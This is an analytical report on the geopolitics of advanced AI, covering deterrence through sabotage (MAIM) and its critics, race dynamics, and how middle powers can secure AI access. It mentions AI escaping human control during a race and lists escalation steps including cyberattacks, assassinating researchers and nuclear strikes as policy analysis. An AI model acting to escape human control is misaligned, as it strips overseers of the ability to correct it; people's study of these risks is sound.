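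The United States faced a similar decline after 1945, because its nuclear monopoly was unlikely to last, yet it did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve that monopoly. A commitment problem gives leaders a reason for war, but reasons against war can outweigh it.

Superintelligence could make the problem unusually severe, according to the forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*. States keep treaties partly because other countries would punish them for cheating, for example by cutting trade, but a state with a decisive strategic advantage would not need to fear this. The post gives a country that alone developed superintelligence a more than 50% chance of gaining this advantage, though the figure is a guess. It adds that rivals might welcome another country's superintelligence, and the wealth it could bring them, if that country could guarantee not to use it against them.

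### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang use this reasoning to forecast that great powers will threaten to sabotage any AI project that could give a rival overwhelming power. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and propose a policy based on it. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

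A rival that builds superintelligence might dominate everyone else if it keeps control of it, and would endanger other countries if it doesn't. A threatened state therefore has reason to stop the project however competent it thinks the rival is. A promise of peaceful intentions would not help much. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that Russia would take no comfort from such assurances from the United States.

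Sabotage also looks feasible at present. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that frontier AI needs data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. The best chips come from a fragile supply chain, and security at most AI companies is lax. A developer that tried to fix all of this would have less time and money for research.

MAIM relies on an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly severe measures. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, lists the following steps, drawing partly on *Superintelligence Strategy* and partly on his own thinking:

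1. cyberattacks on training runs and data centres;
2. covert sabotage, such as hiring local criminals to cut fibre-optic cables;
3. assassinations of leading AI researchers;
4. conventional missile strikes on data centres and the power grid;
5. tactical nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure;
6. nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which would destroy electronics across a continent.

A state would begin with the mildest measures and go further only if its rival carried on. However, the rival could mistake one step for a more serious one. Delaney notes that China seems to have no way to fire long-range missiles at the United States without Americans fearing that they were nuclear. A conventional Chinese strike on an American data centre could therefore look like the start of a nuclear war.

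Hendrycks and Khoja think governments would threaten sabotage anyway, and want to make those threats more predictable. Under their proposal, states would say which activities they might respond to and how, hold regular talks about red lines, and let others verify how their data centres were being used. They would also avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals could no longer disrupt them. Delaney adds that a government that favours MAIM should build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. Leaving projects vulnerable is a lot to ask of the leading developers, because a data centre that stays open to Chinese sabotage is probably open to criminals too.

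Delaney breaks the forecast into three claims and gives each a probability. He is 70% confident that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he sees a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attacks. If that happened, he sees a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25%. These are one researcher's judgements, and raising each by ten points would give 39%, while lowering each by ten would give 15%.

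A six-month delay would nearly wipe out the present American lead in models, though not the lead in compute.

### Objections to sabotage as a deterrent

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr criticised the proposal in the month it appeared, in a RAND commentary titled *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). Mazarr restated their objections in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He doubts that either side would know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. Satellites can show the size of a data centre but not the algorithms running inside it.

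Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They expect MAIM to help by encouraging verification. Verification would be difficult even with the developer's help. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and still could not establish whether the company's acceleration would sustain itself. A foreign intelligence service would usually have less information.

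Even with good information, a government would have to decide when to attack, and the RAND critics see no obvious threshold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* finds that the proposal does not yet meet standard conditions for successful deterrence, such as a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja do offer a red line, the "intelligence recursion," in which AI research and development runs without human help. David Abecassis, another critic, warns that this could lead to superintelligence in days or weeks, too quickly for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months or years in most projections. They also argue that a red line can work without being exact. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Although that threshold is vague,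 no rival has tested it by shutting down the American power grid.

That comparison is less reassuring than it seems, because everyone would notice a national blackout, while AI can take over a company's research gradually, without outsiders seeing it. Delaney describes how a leader could enlarge its data centres and training runs in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack. At Anthropic, AI already speeds up research but people still direct it, so the company has not crossed the red line. A rival enforcing that line would have to know how much the remaining human direction mattered.

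The critics worry most about escalation. Mazarr writes that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He and his colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with both sides watching for a moment of danger that neither could identify. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the race itself creates the danger, and that a known ladder of escalation gives governments options short of war. They also reject the charge that threatening sabotage is coercive, because they regard a bid for total dominance as the first act of aggression.

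The commitment problem would exist without MAIM, but this does not show that a doctrine of sabotage would reduce the danger. In Fearon's account of threats, a bluffing government can issue a bare warning as easily as a serious one can, so rivals tend to discount it. In July 1914 the German foreign secretary expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg" and took little notice of Russian warnings. A state that wants others to believe its threat may have to accept some harm or risk to itself, and Fearon points out that such signals can raise the risk of war. The early steps of MAIM's escalation ladder would convince a rival only if they were dangerous enough for a bluffing government to avoid them.

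MAIM also does not closely resemble the nuclear deterrence that inspired its name. Cold War deterrence depended on each side being able to retaliate after a nuclear first strike. Under MAIM, each side threatens to attack first, which Mazarr considers the reverse of what kept the nuclear peace. Peter Wildeford and Delaney also object that MAIM lacks reliable retaliation and that victims might not know who attacked them.

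Hendrycks and Khoja accept that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) differs from nuclear deterrence. They compare it to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme, and argue that the risk of sabotage can deter a government even if it would never learn who was responsible. They want MAIM to hold only for some years, until states can move to something more stable. But if MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence, the long nuclear peace is no evidence that it would work. Iran is also an imperfect precedent, because it could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

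The RAND critics also doubted that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, because a state that gave up its project would lose about as much as one whose project was sabotaged. If sabotage stopped a racing state 70% of the time and did no other harm, racing would still offer a 30% chance of superintelligence, while giving up would offer none. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the racing state would also have to pay for heavy protection, and would reveal intentions hostile enough for others to justify stronger action. Deterrence would then depend largely on consequences beyond the loss of the project, including the risk of the wider conflict that MAIM aims to avoid.

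### How an unrestricted race could end

Suppose that access to AI outweighs every other influence on international power, and that the best AI also improves AI fastest. The leader's advantage can then only grow. If the superpowers make no agreement, a model built on these assumptions has three possible outcomes:

- one state gains a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else;
- AI escapes human control, and humanity dies out or permanently loses power;
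- a state that is falling behind attacks, and a major war follows.

In this model, if the follower can see or predict the leader's progress, it eventually realises that waiting means total defeat and attacks while it still can. If it cannot see the danger, the race continues until someone wins or loses control.

Transparency can prevent a war that starts because one side misjudges the other's strength, but it cannot solve a commitment problem. In the shipping-route example, the two countries know everything relevant and still fight. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* favours transparency overall but says that a country could become more alarmed as it learned more about a rival's AI. Inspections are more likely to calm a follower if it can also act on what they find.

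The first assumption, that nothing can compensate for weaker AI, rules out several peaceful endings because it means a follower gains nothing by waiting. Yet nuclear weapons can protect a much weaker state, as North Korea's do. Delaney also mentions that the United States and China might keep racing without a war or a decisive winner. The model is also much less informative if progress stalls before AI can automate AI research.

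A race could also make loss of control more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the danger to increase during an intelligence recursion, when developers give AI systems wide freedom to design their successors with little human supervision. Competition discourages developers from slowing down. If a company is three months ahead and needs four months to test a new system properly, it can finish the tests only by giving up its lead. A developer that expected sabotage might have another reason to hurry.

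Fear of losing control of AI can also make restraint more attractive. A RAND study considers whether the race to AGI is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. Suppose, using invented numbers, that superintelligence is worth 10 to whoever controls it and nothing to anyone if control fails. Two countries get 5 each if both hold back, and are equally likely to win if both race.

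| | No risk of losing control | 60% risk of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Race while the other holds back | 10 | 4 |
| Hold back together | 5 | 5 |
| Race against each other | 5 | 2 |
| Hold back while the other races | 0 | 0 |

Without the risk, each country should race whatever the other does. With a 60% risk, a country that trusts its rival to hold back should do the same, because holding back yields 5 and racing yields 4. But if it expects the rival to race, it should race too, because racing yields 2 and holding back yields 0. Two governments could therefore both consider the race too dangerous and still continue it out of distrust. A government that thought loss of control much worse than defeat might hold back even if its rival raced, provided that its own project added substantially to the danger.

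### An arrival that nobody may notice

Whether a follower attacks depends on how close it thinks the leader is to AGI. CNAS divides the competition between the United States and China into four phases: both are pursuing AGI, one is on the cusp of it, only one has it, and both have it. A preventive attack would make most sense while the leader was on the cusp, since afterwards it might be too late.

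CNAS warns that these phases could blur, because AGI's emergence may be "neither discrete nor observable". A government might miss the moment it feared, or think that it had come when it had not. The three-outcome model has no equivalent of the fourth phase, because in that model a follower never gets the chance to catch up.

Mazarr expects progress towards superintelligence to come in many small steps and to be uneven across fields. Discoveries would need validation and products would need factories, so some advantages could take years to appear. If he is right, the shift in power would be closer to the slower version of the shipping-route example, where the leader can buy peace each year. Both his view and the opposite one are judgements about the future, and he accepts that a single profound threshold would change the situation. The recent acceleration at Anthropic shows that the steps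 can come faster, but not that one of them will be decisive.

Governments act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it is true. Mazarr finds little sign that American or Chinese leaders expect a sudden strategic defeat. According to most reports, Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which the use and spread of AI matter as much as having the best model. CNAS concluded in August 2026 that AGI was becoming a higher priority in Beijing but was not the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley.

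These beliefs make a preventive attack less likely soon. They could also leave China unprepared, with less time for the milder measures on the ladder, if AI progressed faster than its leaders expected. Prevention could also appeal to the country that is ahead now. CNAS recommends that American officials hold an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

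### What a follower could do instead

Catching up is much less dangerous than attacking. An article in Lawfare argues that new weapons were already spreading rapidly between countries before the digital era, and that AI should spread faster because digital technology is easier to copy. Diffusion weakens the commitment problem, because a government that expects to catch up has less reason to fear a steep loss of power. But catching up becomes difficult if the leader keeps its best models secret and improves them faster than others can imitate them. The effort to catch up can also become a permanent expense, and Powell shows that a state may prefer war if arming itself indefinitely would cost more than trying to remove the threat.

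A rival that cannot build a leading model could steal one. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford thinks China very likely could steal a model if it wanted to, although AI may change the balance between hackers and defenders. CNAS advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first. Theft is less provocative than sabotage because it leaves the leader's project running, and it gives the thief something useful. Stealing a model would not remove the danger of losing control, because a model that its developer cannot control would be no safer in another country.

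Tighter security would help a leading country protect its AI models from theft and sabotage, but it might also make a military attack more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if they lost hope of sabotaging or stealing their rivals' models.

Countries that are behind could also form an alliance. Under Europe 2031's assumptions, however, all the countries outside the United States would together have less than half as much AI compute as the United States in 2031. Their control over essential supplies, such as Dutch chipmaking machines, could be more useful than their combined compute. A weaker country might instead join the leader and hope for good treatment, a choice known as the "Vassal's Wager".

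Bargaining could work if the leader gave up part of its advantage before the follower decided to attack. Fearon notes that a rising state can have an incentive to do so, and that European states that gained territory sometimes allowed their rivals compensating gains. In the shipping-route example, the leader would have to keep the follower's later chance of winning at about 44% or higher. An AI leader might similarly share chips or models, though this would strengthen a country it distrusted.

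Delaney considers a different kind of commitment, in which the United States could build its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to create a successor without the same rule. The United States might not want to accept such a strict limit, and China would need a way to verify that the AI had been built this way.

Mazarr would have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. He also wants the United States to protect and disperse its data centres, prepare society for AI-related attacks and avoid falling far behind. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours making AI systems and their infrastructure more resilient. This conflicts directly with MAIM, which needs data centres to remain vulnerable. The disagreement is largely about how suddenly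 AI could bring dominance. If the change is gradual, better protection makes an attack less tempting, but if one country could leap ahead, that protection might take away its rival's last chance to stop it.

A follower could also accept the leader's superiority. China might lose less by doing so than the term "decisive advantage" implies. Delaney points out that even a country certain of victory might decide that subduing China isn't worth the lost trade, the resources diverted from its own growth and the risk to its cities if any Chinese nuclear weapons survived. A country with no nuclear weapons, no nuclear-armed ally and no means of disrupting the leader's AI may have no option but to accept the leader's superiority.

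## What happens to countries that do not build the most capable AI?

Most governments can neither build the most capable AI nor stop others from building it, so they will have to rent it, copy it or do without it. If a country relies on a foreign supplier, the supplier's power over it depends on how badly each side would suffer if the trade stopped. Reliance alone is not enough, since almost every country imports fuel or medicine without falling under anyone's control.

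### Trade as power

The economist Albert Hirschman developed this idea in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which examined Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours. In 1938 Germany bought more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2% of German trade. Both countries gained from the trade, but Germany had little need to make threats because ending it would have ruined many Bulgarian farmers while few Germans would have noticed.

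Hirschman argues that when two countries trade, the one that could better withstand a break in trade has influence over the other. A country is more exposed if it gains a lot from the trade and if finding other buyers and suppliers would be slow and painful. It is also more exposed if powerful groups at home depend on the trade for income, because they will press their government to stay on good terms with the partner.

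Importing AI could create all of these weaknesses. A country whose hospitals and tax office run on an American model gains a lot from it. To replace the model, the country would have to rewrite software, retrain staff and test everything again. Local companies that had built their products on the model would lobby against any dispute with the US government. The more successfully the country uses foreign AI, the more dependent it becomes, even if the supplier has no political aims.

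Hirschman mainly studied trade between pairs of countries, while Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) is about global networks in which most traffic passes through a few hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub can use it to gather information (the "panopticon effect") or to shut an opponent out (the "chokepoint effect"). SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, has been used in both ways. American officials searched its records for terrorist finance after the attacks of September 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

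Closed AI models offer the same two opportunities. Washington can order American developers to refuse foreign customers, as it briefly did in June 2026. Customers' questions also reach the developers' computers, so a trade ministry that used an American model to prepare for talks with Washington could reveal its negotiating position, unless contracts and encryption kept the questions private. The ministry could avoid both problems by running an open-weight model on its own machines.

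Other countries control some of the hubs. Marks argues in *Chokepoints Cut Both Ways* that even in a world dominated by the United States and China, both depend on supply chains that no single state can fully control. The Netherlands has a small share of world trade but a monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines. If the Netherlands and the United States can each hurt the other, Hirschman's test is which could hold out longer.

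### Leicht's permanent periphery

Anton Leicht (2026) argues in the Asterisk essay *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that superior AI could make that contest permanently one-sided. He focuses on the 193 countries that have no frontier developer to tax and regulate. His argument depends on AI continuing to improve, perhaps at an increasing rate, and on American developers taking most of the economic gains. He also assumes that AI will eventually dominate the economy and statecraft, so that power goes to whoever uses the best AI.

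Under those assumptions, Americans who lose their jobs to AI still have protections that foreigners lack. They vote for the government that regulates the developers, and it can tax the developers' profits and redistribute the money. A Portuguese worker who loses a job to the same AI has no vote in American elections, and Portugal cannot tax most of the profits.

A country can also suffer from AI it does not use. Criminals elsewhere can attack its companies with AI, and foreign manufacturers who use AI can undercut its exports. But to gain from AI, the country needs access to good models and an economy that can use them.

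Leicht expects countries on the periphery to keep growing, and their citizens might live better than they do today, but their economies would shrink relative to the rest of the world's. As an invented example, suppose a country produces 3% of world output and grows by 3% a year, while the rest of the world grows by 10%. After 20 years its economy is about 80% larger, but its share of world output has fallen to 0.8%. Threatening to close its market would then put little pressure on other countries, and it could afford only a small fraction of the weapons that they could buy.

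The essay acknowledges that economists disagree about whether AI will replace workers on a large scale, that some benefits would reach the periphery anyway, and that it is uncertain whether frontier models will keep a clear advantage over those a few months behind. Leicht gives two reasons they might. Companies behind the frontier are falling further behind the leaders in money and compute. And in areas such as hacking and financial trading, AI systems compete directly, so no model is good enough if the opponent's is better.

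The assumption that American developers take most of the gains is the weakest of the three. If their customers kept most of the gains, countries that do not build frontier AI could grow almost as fast as the United States. Leicht's argument would then apply mainly to security, where a rival's better system can do harm no matter who profits from it.

In his view, countries are most likely to end up on the periphery by trying to become self-sufficient. A government that shuts out foreign AI to protect a domestic developer forces its other companies to use worse AI. Their products become less competitive, so they need protection too. Taiwan and South Korea succeeded by protecting their industries for a time and then returning to world markets, but they were growing faster than the countries they competed with. An ageing European country that tried this now would probably be even further behind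 the frontier when it returned.

### The Vassal's Wager

A weaker country could instead ally with one superpower, help it win and hope for good treatment. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), the source of the three-outcome model discussed earlier, calls this the Vassal's Wager. The ally benefits only if the superpower is first to develop overwhelmingly powerful AI, keeps control of it, avoids a war with its rivals and respects the ally's sovereignty afterwards.

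These conditions multiply. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that the patron has a 0.6 chance of winning. Given that it wins, it has a 0.8 chance of keeping control, then a 0.8 chance of avoiding a great war, and finally a 0.7 chance of respecting its ally. The wager succeeds with probability

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.27

Even if the patron were certain to keep its word, this would rise only to 0.38. Most of the danger comes from events that the ally can hardly influence.

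The wager may still be reasonable despite the low number, because a neutral country would also suffer from a great war or from AI that escaped control. Suppose that both superpowers were equally likely to keep control and avoid war, and that a victorious rival would not respect the patron's allies. A neutral country would then do better than the ally only if the winner, whoever it was, had more than a 0.42 chance (0.6 × 0.7) of respecting neutrals. A country that expected both superpowers to treat neutrals badly would therefore have reason to take the wager.

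The fourth condition leaves the ally dependent on the superpower's goodwill. A superpower with overwhelming AI would no longer need the ally's bases, votes or factories, and the ally would have no recourse if the superpower broke its promises. The commitment problem therefore applies to promises made to friends as well. An ally that wants more than a promise must obtain it while the superpower still needs its help.

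Nuclear weapons might protect Britain and France from invasion, but *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* doubts that such countries could use them to stop a superpower's AI programme. The superpower might not believe their threat, because their red line would be unclear, like the one proposed for sabotage, and they would have no milder step to take first.

### What middle powers hold, and for how long

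Middle powers are countries with real economic or diplomatic weight that do not lead in frontier AI. Several control something the leaders need. The table lists their main assets and what could make each less valuable to a leader with superior AI.

| Asset | Why a leader needs it now | What could end the need |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography (the Netherlands) | Only ASML makes the most advanced machines | A domestic copy, or a different way to make chips |
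| Chip fabrication (Taiwan) | One company makes most AI chips | Equally good factories in the leader's own country |
| Fast memory (South Korea) | AI chips cannot work well without it | More production elsewhere, or chips that need less |
| Markets | Foreign customers help to pay for development | A home economy that outgrows the rest |
| Energy and building sites | American developers are short of both | Faster construction at home |
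| Skilled people and factories | New designs still require physical production | Robots that can build factories and other robots |

Countries that supply chips and memory have the fastest leverage over an AI leader, because a leader that received no new ones would soon fall behind. A halt in ASML's sales of chipmaking machines would take longer to have an effect. Existing factories could keep producing for years, although they would lose access to ASML's engineers and spare parts. A leader that expected a dispute could reduce its suppliers' leverage by building up stocks or moving production. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, already makes some advanced chips in Arizona.

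Lithography may keep its value longer because it is hard to copy. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that superpowers will build domestic supply chains within "a handful of years". China has not managed to replace ASML's best machines since it was barred from buying them in 2019, so human engineers seem to need longer than that. Nobody has tested how much superior AI would speed up the work.

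An ally can lose its leverage over the leader while it is still the only supplier of machines the leader needs. Suppose, again with invented figures, that after a break between them the leader would lose 2% of its yearly output for each year it lacks the ally's machines, and the ally would lose 1% of its own for each year it lacks the leader's AI. The leader needs six years to build its own machines and the ally needs two to find other AI. The leader would lose 12% of a year's output and the ally 2%, so the ally can bear a break better. A few years later, AI has cut the leader's replacement time to six months, and the ally uses AI so widely that it would lose 4% for each year without it. If the ally still needs two years to find other AI, the leader would now lose 1% in a break and the ally 8%.

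Foreign markets matter less to the leader as its own economy grows, just as Bulgaria's market mattered little to Germany in Hirschman's example. The value of energy is harder to judge. The power needed to train frontier models has been doubling every year, according to Chatham House, the British foreign affairs institute, and this favours countries with cheap electricity. But hosting data centres can also expose a country to attack. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) reports that Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates during the war of 2026.

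Some skills could lose their value much later than others. AI that replaced researchers would make university graduates less useful to a leader long before it could replace the technicians who run a German machine-tool factory. Leicht therefore expects manufacturing skill in Germany, Italy and Japan, and drug production in India, to remain valuable after AI becomes very good at design. He adds that no such advantage is permanent, but that a country can use the income from one to find the next.

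Using an asset as a threat also hurts its owner. Taiwan can hardly stop selling chips to the country it relies on for protection. Leicht's earlier essay *The Awareness Gap* described restrictions on ASML's exports as a possible "desperation move" for countries that expected to lose from AI, even if they damaged the Dutch and European economies.

A country with superior AI might also remain dependent on foreign suppliers. RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* predicts that the gap between middle powers and great powers will grow, but that continuing reliance on outside resources will keep the leaders from turning AI into geopolitical dominance. These predictions are compatible, because Germany could fall far behind the United States in total power and still make a component essential to American data centres.

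### Choosing a strategy

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets out four strategies for middle powers. They can align with a superpower, specialise in one part of the AI supply chain, share resources with each other, or hedge by using several suppliers. Other researchers emphasise open-weight models more, which a country could combine with any of these strategies.

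The United Arab Emirates shows what a country can get by aligning with the United States. It gave up on full technological independence and became the first foreign partner in Stargate, an American data-centre programme. In return it received advanced models and very large investments. It had money, energy and a useful location to bargain with, and Chatham House considers it a valued partner rather than a vassal. A poorer country would have less to offer. Chatham House advises any country that aligns to put its access rights in a formal agreement and keep enough engineers to switch to another system if the relationship fails.

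Forethought, the research organisation behind the earlier argument about outgrowing the world, has published a more confrontational plan. Middle powers would ask for access to American AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, and for comparable access for their armed forces. In exchange, they would supply chips, host data centres and support American foreign policy. If Washington refused, they would sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. The plan is, by its own account, far outside what politicians now consider acceptable. The threat would work only if China would share its best AI and Washington would make concessions rather than treat its allies as enemies.

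Leicht likewise wants countries to offer sites, money and electricity for American data centres in exchange for access to the models that run there. He thinks the United States would hesitate to break such a deal because it would lose computing power it had already paid for. The economist Cristina Caffarra disagrees, arguing in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026) that integration with American developers would lead to Europe's further capture.

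Hirschman's theory supports part of each position. A data centre on German soil gives Germany something it could seize or switch off, and the chips could run an open-weight model if the American developer withdrew its model. But the data centre also creates local businesses that would suffer from a dispute and urge the German government to avoid one. The deal protects Germany better if the government can legally take over the data centre and has practised running it.

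A country that specialises is trying to produce the next ASML or TSMC. Chatham House suggests that governments concentrate on one or two areas where they already have strengths, and block foreign purchases of important companies. It considers Google's 2014 purchase of DeepMind, for over $500 million, a major strategic failure for Britain. Choosing the right area is difficult because the most useful component of the 2030s may not exist yet. Success can also attract domestic and foreign rivals that make the component replaceable.

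Middle powers could also pool their resources. *Middle power AI agency* (Brookings, 2026) proposes that Europe, Japan and South Korea share large training runs and data centres but control their own applications. The goal is "modular sovereignty", which means having enough alternatives in chips, models, data and cloud services that no single supplier can force political concessions. Brookings would start with Noetra, a Japanese project with 44 investors that is developing AI for robots and factories. The plan would concentrate on hospitals, power grids, railways and defence, where customers may reject a foreign-controlled system whatever its price.

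The money for this does not yet exist. Brookings estimates that a credible effort would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most plausible European and national schemes could provide tens of billions. In July 2026 the European Union invited bids for up to seven large AI data centres, with up to €10 billion of public money. Five American companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026 alone. The planned Noetra cluster would use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it would still need American permission.

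Brookings identifies government purchasing as a larger source of money. Public bodies in the European Union buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. Committing 5% of that to shared AI projects would provide €100 billion a year in guaranteed sales, although hospitals and railways might get worse products. Leicht warns about this drawback, but it would be smaller if the commitment covered only systems where control really mattered.

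*Capability club*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, also proposes that middle powers pool their AI development, but with some of the investment going to new kinds of AI. If today's methods reach their limits, the current leaders' large data centres would matter less. A small investment in new approaches is reasonable, but relying mainly on them is risky, because that strategy succeeds only if the leaders' approach stops working and they do not find the replacement first.

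Using open-weight models costs far less than building frontier models. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian institute oiip, argues that countries outside the superpower contest can meet their strategic needs this way, because open models have repeatedly caught up with the frontier within months. The Tony Blair Institute would also make data, tools and tests open. But countries that rely on open models still depend on foreign developers to publish new ones. Leicht thinks Chinese companies may be starting to abandon open publication. If they do, the strategy would slowly become less effective, even though countries would keep the models they already have.

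Japan hedges by combining American chips and cloud services with domestic companies and its own Japanese-language models. Kazakhstan hedges more openly. It joined the rival American and Chinese AI groupings within weeks of each other in 2026, as Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them* reports, and has attracted investment from both sides. Hedging makes it easier to switch suppliers, but a country needs skilled engineers to keep the different systems working together, and each superpower may suspect it of helping the other. Hedging also fails if the suppliers restrict access at the same time.

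### Why the advice conflicts

Much of this disagreement comes from different expectations about AI. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues, 2026) describes four scenarios, which differ in whether frontier progress is fast or slow and whether the "frontier premium" is large or small. The frontier premium is the gap between the best systems and cheap alternatives such as open models. The scenarios are called Chokepoint World, Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Adopt for Advantage.

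Chokepoint World combines fast progress with a large gap. Huge amounts of compute bring dramatic improvements, developers learn to prevent distillation and keep their methods secret, and the United States maintains its lead in chips. Washington then has reason and ability to ration the best models. Allied governments might get some access, but the public would get little. Winter-Levy and colleagues suggest that some middle powers would do best in this world to secure a position in the supply chain that makes the United States reluctant to cut them off.

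Leicht and Forethought mostly write about this kind of world, so they treat access as urgent and doubt that middle powers could catch up on their own. If progress were equally fast but open models stayed close behind, permission to use the best models would matter much less, and countries' success would depend on how quickly their companies and ministries changed the way they worked. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, from the British defence institute RUSI, assumes that the gap is small in practice. It argues that models close to the best are good enough for most work in factories, hospitals and shipping, though not for some military uses.

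The speed of AI progress matters most for plans to build models. Noetra expects its main robotics model in about 2030, and the first of the EU's large data centres should open in mid-2028. Those dates are acceptable if progress is slow. If AI-driven research accelerates progress, the models could be obsolete by the time they are released, and paying for access to other countries' models might have bought more security. The case for pooling resources would be strongest if progress were slow and the gap between the leading models and the rest were large, because middle powers would then have a reason to build their own models and enough time to do it.

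Brookings and Forethought also disagree about whether middle powers should make threats. Brookings warns against using European and Asian supplies to apply pressure, because this would provoke the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid. Forethought expects the United States to need its allies less each year, so their threats may become worthless if they wait. The disagreement has more to do with how long mutual dependence will last than with the quality of models. Restraint has few drawbacks and keeps an alliance together if the dependence lasts, but if it is about to end, middle powers that hold back will miss the only years in which they could demand a binding guarantee.

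The Carnegie group thinks supply-chain leverage is valuable in almost every scenario, and most valuable where AI threatens middle powers most. That makes it a good choice for a government that does not know which scenario to expect. But the rapid progress that makes leverage so valuable in Chokepoint World could also help the leader replace the supplier, so a government should not assume it can wait for a crisis to use its leverage.

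Poorer countries have fewer of these choices. Many have no important place in the supply chain, little money for data centres and a market too small to matter to a superpower. They can still use open models and accept offers from both sides. One advantage, Leicht notes, is that a country without strategic assets cannot waste them on a failed attempt at independence.

### The case for optimism

A country can gain from a technology it did not invent. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Jeffrey Ding (2024) argues that spreading general-purpose technologies through a whole economy matters more than inventing them first. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in much of the new science, but the United States trained far more ordinary engineers to use new machines and became the largest industrial power. If he is right, a country that used six-month-old AI throughout its economy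 could do better than one that used the newest AI in a few companies.

Forethought argues that users might keep most of the benefit of AI because it creates value only together with other things, such as factories, workers, expert knowledge and trusted brands, and most of these are outside the United States. Competition between developers would also hold down the price of AI. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators captured only about 2% of the value of their innovations, and nearly all the rest went to consumers.

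The size of that share matters greatly. Suppose that all frontier developers are American, and that users divide the remaining gains in proportion to today's output, of which the United States produces about a quarter. If developers captured 2% of the value, the United States would receive about 27% of the total. If they captured 20%, it would receive 40%, and at 80% it would receive 85%. The periphery Leicht describes resembles the 80% case, while earlier technologies were closer to the 2% case.

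Earlier technologies are an imperfect guide because AI might replace factory workers and experts instead of making them more productive. A developer whose AI could design drugs without human help might earn more by starting its own drug company than by renting the AI to Swiss drug companies. Patients would still gain from cheaper drugs, but Switzerland would lose an industry that other countries need. So the optimistic case is strongest while AI still needs a lot of human and physical help.

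Competition can also protect a customer's freedom. In Pettit's terms, a supplier cannot dominate a customer who can easily leave, however much the customer buys. Choosing between OpenAI and Google would protect a country against high prices from either company, but not against an order from Washington to both. To protect itself from a foreign government, the country would need a supplier in another jurisdiction or a model that runs at home. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* argues that a group such as India, France and Japan could combine their strengths and threaten to switch suppliers more credibly than any of them could alone.

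Open-weight models also limit how much a foreign supplier can take away. If the best closed model makes a hospital 30% more productive and an open one makes it 25% more productive, a hospital that is cut off can switch to the open model and lose only the difference. For most civilian work, the supplier's power is therefore no greater than the gap between the best closed model and the best open one.

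Security is different because the harm from having older AI depends on how good an opponent's AI is. A power company with a six-month-old model might be able to defend itself against attackers using the same model but not against a state using a much better one. The leader's advantage may not last long. In *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026), RAND expects AI-driven breakthroughs to reach America's rivals rapidly, and urges Washington to use the short period before they spread to build lasting advantages. During that period, a weaker country would have to rely on older AI or whatever access its supplier allowed.

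## What did the access restrictions of 2026 show about relying on a foreign supplier?

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models. Anthropic had no way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone for almost three weeks. The episode is a rare real-world test of what happens to customers when a foreign government withdraws AI they use. By the time of the order, Anthropic had spent two months deciding for itself who could use its strongest model.

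### Project Glasswing

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. It let an attacker crash any computer running OpenBSD just by connecting to it.

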